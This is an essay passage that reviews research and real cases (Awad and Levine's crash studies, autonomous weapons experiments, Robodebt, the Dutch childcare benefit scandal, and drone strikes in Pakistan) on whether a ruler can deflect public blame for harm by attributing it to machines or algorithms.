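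The first 240 participants had shown no clear difference, so the researchers recruited more. Extending a study this way makes a false positive more likely, although they registered the extension before running it. Five replications found the same pattern, including one with 1,503 people in Britain, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, a ruler is more like the company than the algorithm, and the company got less protection from outrage. In another of the studies, 458 people rated their outrage at the company itself before and after learning that it discriminated.

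| Outrage at the company | Human screener | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 11 | 24 |
| After | 60 | 65 |
| Increase | 49 | 41 |

The news added less outrage when an algorithm was responsible, but people had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, and the final levels of outrage did not differ significantly. A ruler should care most about the final level, since people decide whether to protest by how angry they are, not by how much angrier they have become. On other measures, the company fared better if it had used an algorithm. 225 men rated its legal liability for intentional discrimination at 49 out of 100 if it had used an algorithm and 67 if it had used a person.

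People's outrage also depended on who had made the algorithm. It was as high as for a human culprit (5.8 on a seven-point scale) when the programmers worked for a firm known for treating women badly, but fell to 5.0 when they worked for an egalitarian firm. A ruler whom an ethnic minority already regards as an enemy is in the position of the first firm, so he could expect blaming his software to do little to reduce their outrage.

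Even the basic finding is disputed. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the contradiction.

A ruler may gain less from reduced outrage than from having a culprit to punish. Suppose, borrowing the hiring scores, that a killing by a policeman causes 73 points of anger and one by a machine causes 61, and that all of the anger falls on the ruler unless he offers someone else to blame. The machine is then better for him only if punishing the policeman would have removed fewer than 12 of the 73 points, or about 16 per cent.

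### Keeping a person in the loop

A ruler might get both advantages by having a person supervise the machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Some of the cars had two drivers, one who drove and one who was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the human more.

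The next table shows how much the 382 people in one study held the car or its manufacturer responsible when nobody prevented the death.

| Who was driving | Blame on the car or its maker (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 |
| Machine, with a human supervising | 59.5 |
| Human, with a machine supervising | 48.5 |

Adding a human supervisor reduced the blame placed on the industry by 16 points, although the machine had made the same mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Rafaela Vasquez was in this position as the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

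The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. In the two earliest studies, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine when both were at fault. When Awad and Levine presented the crashes as newspaper articles to 375 people, the gap was 11 points. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read similar articles, it was under 3 points. Most demographic groups still blamed the human more, but that gap is too small for a ruler to base a strategy on.

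*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes an experiment in which 149 participants at a German university solved puzzles. Each then chose whether his own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's bonus. For some the delegate was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as people did. The participant whose bonus was at stake could reward the decision-maker by adding up to €4 to his pay, or punish him by taking up to €4 away.

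People were fairly generous even after a bad result. On average, they gave €0.85 to someone whose own wrong answer had cost them the bonus, and €1.30 to someone who had relied on a faulty algorithm. Relying on a faulty person made almost no difference (€0.73 against €0.83). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people evade punishment.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested each difference separately and found only one statistically significant, which does not establish that the two differ from each other. Based on their published figures, a gap this large between the two differences would occur by chance about one time in five. Participants also did not exploit the supposed advantage, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm than to a person.

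### Killing in war

Fewer experiments concern weapons. In *AI in the Sky*, Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz (2019) described a choice between striking a terrorist compound, at the risk of killing a child, and calling off the strike, at the risk of a terrorist attack. A human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone made the decision. More than 80 per cent of the people willing to judge the machines morally thought that each of the three should strike. But the blame people assigned for striking or calling off the strike depended on whether a human made the decision. The researchers suggest that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command whose approval partly justified the strike, and were less inclined to see a machine that way.

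The experiment most relevant to rulers is James Igoe Walsh's *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), in which Americans read about military operations that went wrong. When an autonomous weapon was responsible, they still held political and military leaders accountable, and they also blamed the people who had designed and programmed it. *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?* compared reactions to a failed operation by regular troops and by a private company. It suggests that using a company may increase the blame on leaders, because the public sees contractors as inferior.

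Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a different case, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. For a ruler hoping to avoid blame, this result is more encouraging than Walsh's. The two results may be compatible, because people can excuse an officer a little and still hold his government to account.

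Most people also want someone to suffer for a crime, and a machine can't suffer. Eng and Yam found in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people punish machines for wrongdoing but feel less satisfied afterwards that justice has been done. Much of the public's anger might therefore remain after a ruler scraps a faulty robot in public. People could direct some of it at the engineers. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people blamed the developer more when a medical system's decision led to a patient's death. Their attitude to the system did not depend on whether it could explain its decisions, so a ruler may gain little by publishing how his machines work.

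Courts could also provide someone to blame. Some legal scholars fear that nobody will be accountable when an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target, but Bo (2025) disputes that such gaps are inevitable in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. If Bo is right, a ruler could still put a commander or an engineer on trial, and in this respect machines would change the ruler's position less than the second prediction assumes.

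In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025), Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer asked Americans how much they blamed drone operators for mistakes that killed civilians. They did not ask how much Americans blamed whoever sent the operator, which a ruler would want to know.

### What the experiments leave out

The people in these experiments had not been harmed themselves. In the British hiring study, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, while among women the difference was smaller and statistically uncertain. The brother of a man killed by a machine might be just as outraged as if a person had killed him. Since uprisings tend to begin with people who can imagine themselves as the victim, the reactions of detached readers probably understate the danger to a ruler.

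Participants also typically read a few paragraphs about a single case, with no video and no mention of previous killings. Awad and Levine acknowledge that real reports contain more upsetting details and that community leaders influence how people react. Footage could soften or intensify that reaction. It might show a glitch that nobody intended, or a machine following a wounded man down a street, which would be harder to explain as a glitch.

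The largest gap in the evidence concerns dictatorships, because most participants lived in democracies, where blaming a leader is safe and voters can act on it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, but Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more overall. They may trust their government more or be careful about what they say in a survey. Either way, support for a weapon before it has hurt anyone is weak evidence of whom people would blame afterwards.

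### Two benefit scandals

Governments have already harmed very large numbers of people with automated systems, though with debt notices instead of weapons. Australia's Robodebt scheme checked the income that people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency against their tax records. The agency needed a person's income for each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a yearly figure, so the software divided that figure by 26.

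Suppose a woman is unemployed for half the year and claims benefits, truthfully reporting no income. She then finds a job and earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000. The software spreads this over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight even for the months when she had no income. It sends her a bill, and she has to find old payslips to prove that she does not owe the money. The government raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people this way.

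At first the government blamed the recipients. When many people complained in early 2017, ministers insisted that the system was working. The governing coalition won an election in May 2019 while the scheme was still running. That November the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund the money. Ministers came under much closer scrutiny after the coalition lost power in 2022 and the new government set up a royal commission. The commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "crude and cruel" and that Scott Morrison, the minister who took it to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct.

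The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefit as fraudsters. From 2013, a risk-scoring system helped officials choose which claims to check, and it counted lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then demanded back a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. The country's highest administrative court upheld this practice until 2019.

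People first blamed the officials, because hardly anyone outside the tax authority knew about the software. The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019. The role of nationality in the scoring became clear only in 2020, when the data protection authority investigated. That December a parliamentary inquiry found failures by ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, and on 15 January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned.

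An election was due two months later anyway. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first and he formed another government, so even a collective resignation did him little harm. In both countries, it took years of work by courts, journalists and legislators before blame moved from the system and its officials to ministers. A dictator can obstruct all three groups. He also has less to lose from an official finding against him, since voters cannot remove him, but crowds may gather against him without waiting for an inquiry.

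### Reactions to drone strikes

American drone strikes in Pakistan come closer to the physical harm armed machines would do, although human crews controlled the drones. Researchers disagree about whether the strikes increased militancy. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi (2016) found that militant attacks in Pakistan's tribal areas were less frequent and less deadly in weeks with strikes. Aqil Shah (2018) interviewed 167 people from North Waziristan, where most strikes took place, and found little sign that the strikes had driven people to join militant groups.

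Rafat Mahmood and Michael Jetter (2023) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that strikes led to more terrorism in Pakistan and more hostility to the United States. The effect of strikes is hard to isolate because the Americans may strike when they expect an attack, so Mahmood and Jetter compared windy days with calm ones. Drones fly badly in strong gusts, and the wind should not otherwise affect whether militants attack.

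These results may be more compatible than they seem, because a strike can kill or scatter the fighters in one district and still provoke attacks elsewhere in the country, which a study of the tribal areas alone would miss. The wind method assumes that the weather influences attacks only through its effect on drone strikes. None of the three studies compares drones with soldiers who killed the same number of people, so they cannot show whether the absence of a pilot made Pakistanis more or less angry. Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that drones had important but nuanced effects on American public support for military action.

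Rulers have also hidden who is responsible for drone strikes. According to leaked American cables, Pakistan's prime minister said in 2008 that his government would protest in parliament about the strikes and then ignore them. In 2010 President Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen told an American general, "We'll continue saying the bombs are ours, not yours." Saleh evidently thought it safer to claim the attacks than to admit he had let foreigners carry them out.

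### When blame reaches the ruler

People can blame a ruler for what a machine does only if they know it is his. That is easy to tell when a police launcher is bolted to a checkpoint, and harder with a small drone that anyone could have bought. They must also connect what the machine did to a decision at the top. Australia's Robodebt scheme was a government budget measure, so ministers could not present it as the work of a rogue office. In Henan, nobody could point to an order from Beijing to turn protesters' Covid health codes red, and punishing five local officials was apparently enough to keep the blame from reaching the central government.

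Leaders are not automatically blamed when there is no human culprit below them. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The military first defended the strike, then admitted its mistake after journalists used video to show that the target was an aid worker. It punished nobody. Nobody doubted that the drone was American, but President Joe Biden faced no serious consequences, perhaps because the victims were foreigners and the strike was one incident at the end of a long war.

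Repeated killings make it much harder to blame a malfunction. Suppose people initially see a 10 per cent chance that the killings are deliberate policy, and think each killing is three times as likely under such a policy as under honest error. The chance rises to 25 per cent after one killing, 50 per cent after two and 90 per cent after four.

This treats the killings as independent. If every machine ran the same faulty program, a series of identical deaths would be weaker evidence that the ruler wanted them. But once people know about the fault, each further death results from his decision to leave the machines on. Australia's ministers had heard the complaints about Robodebt by January 2017 and kept it running for nearly three more years.
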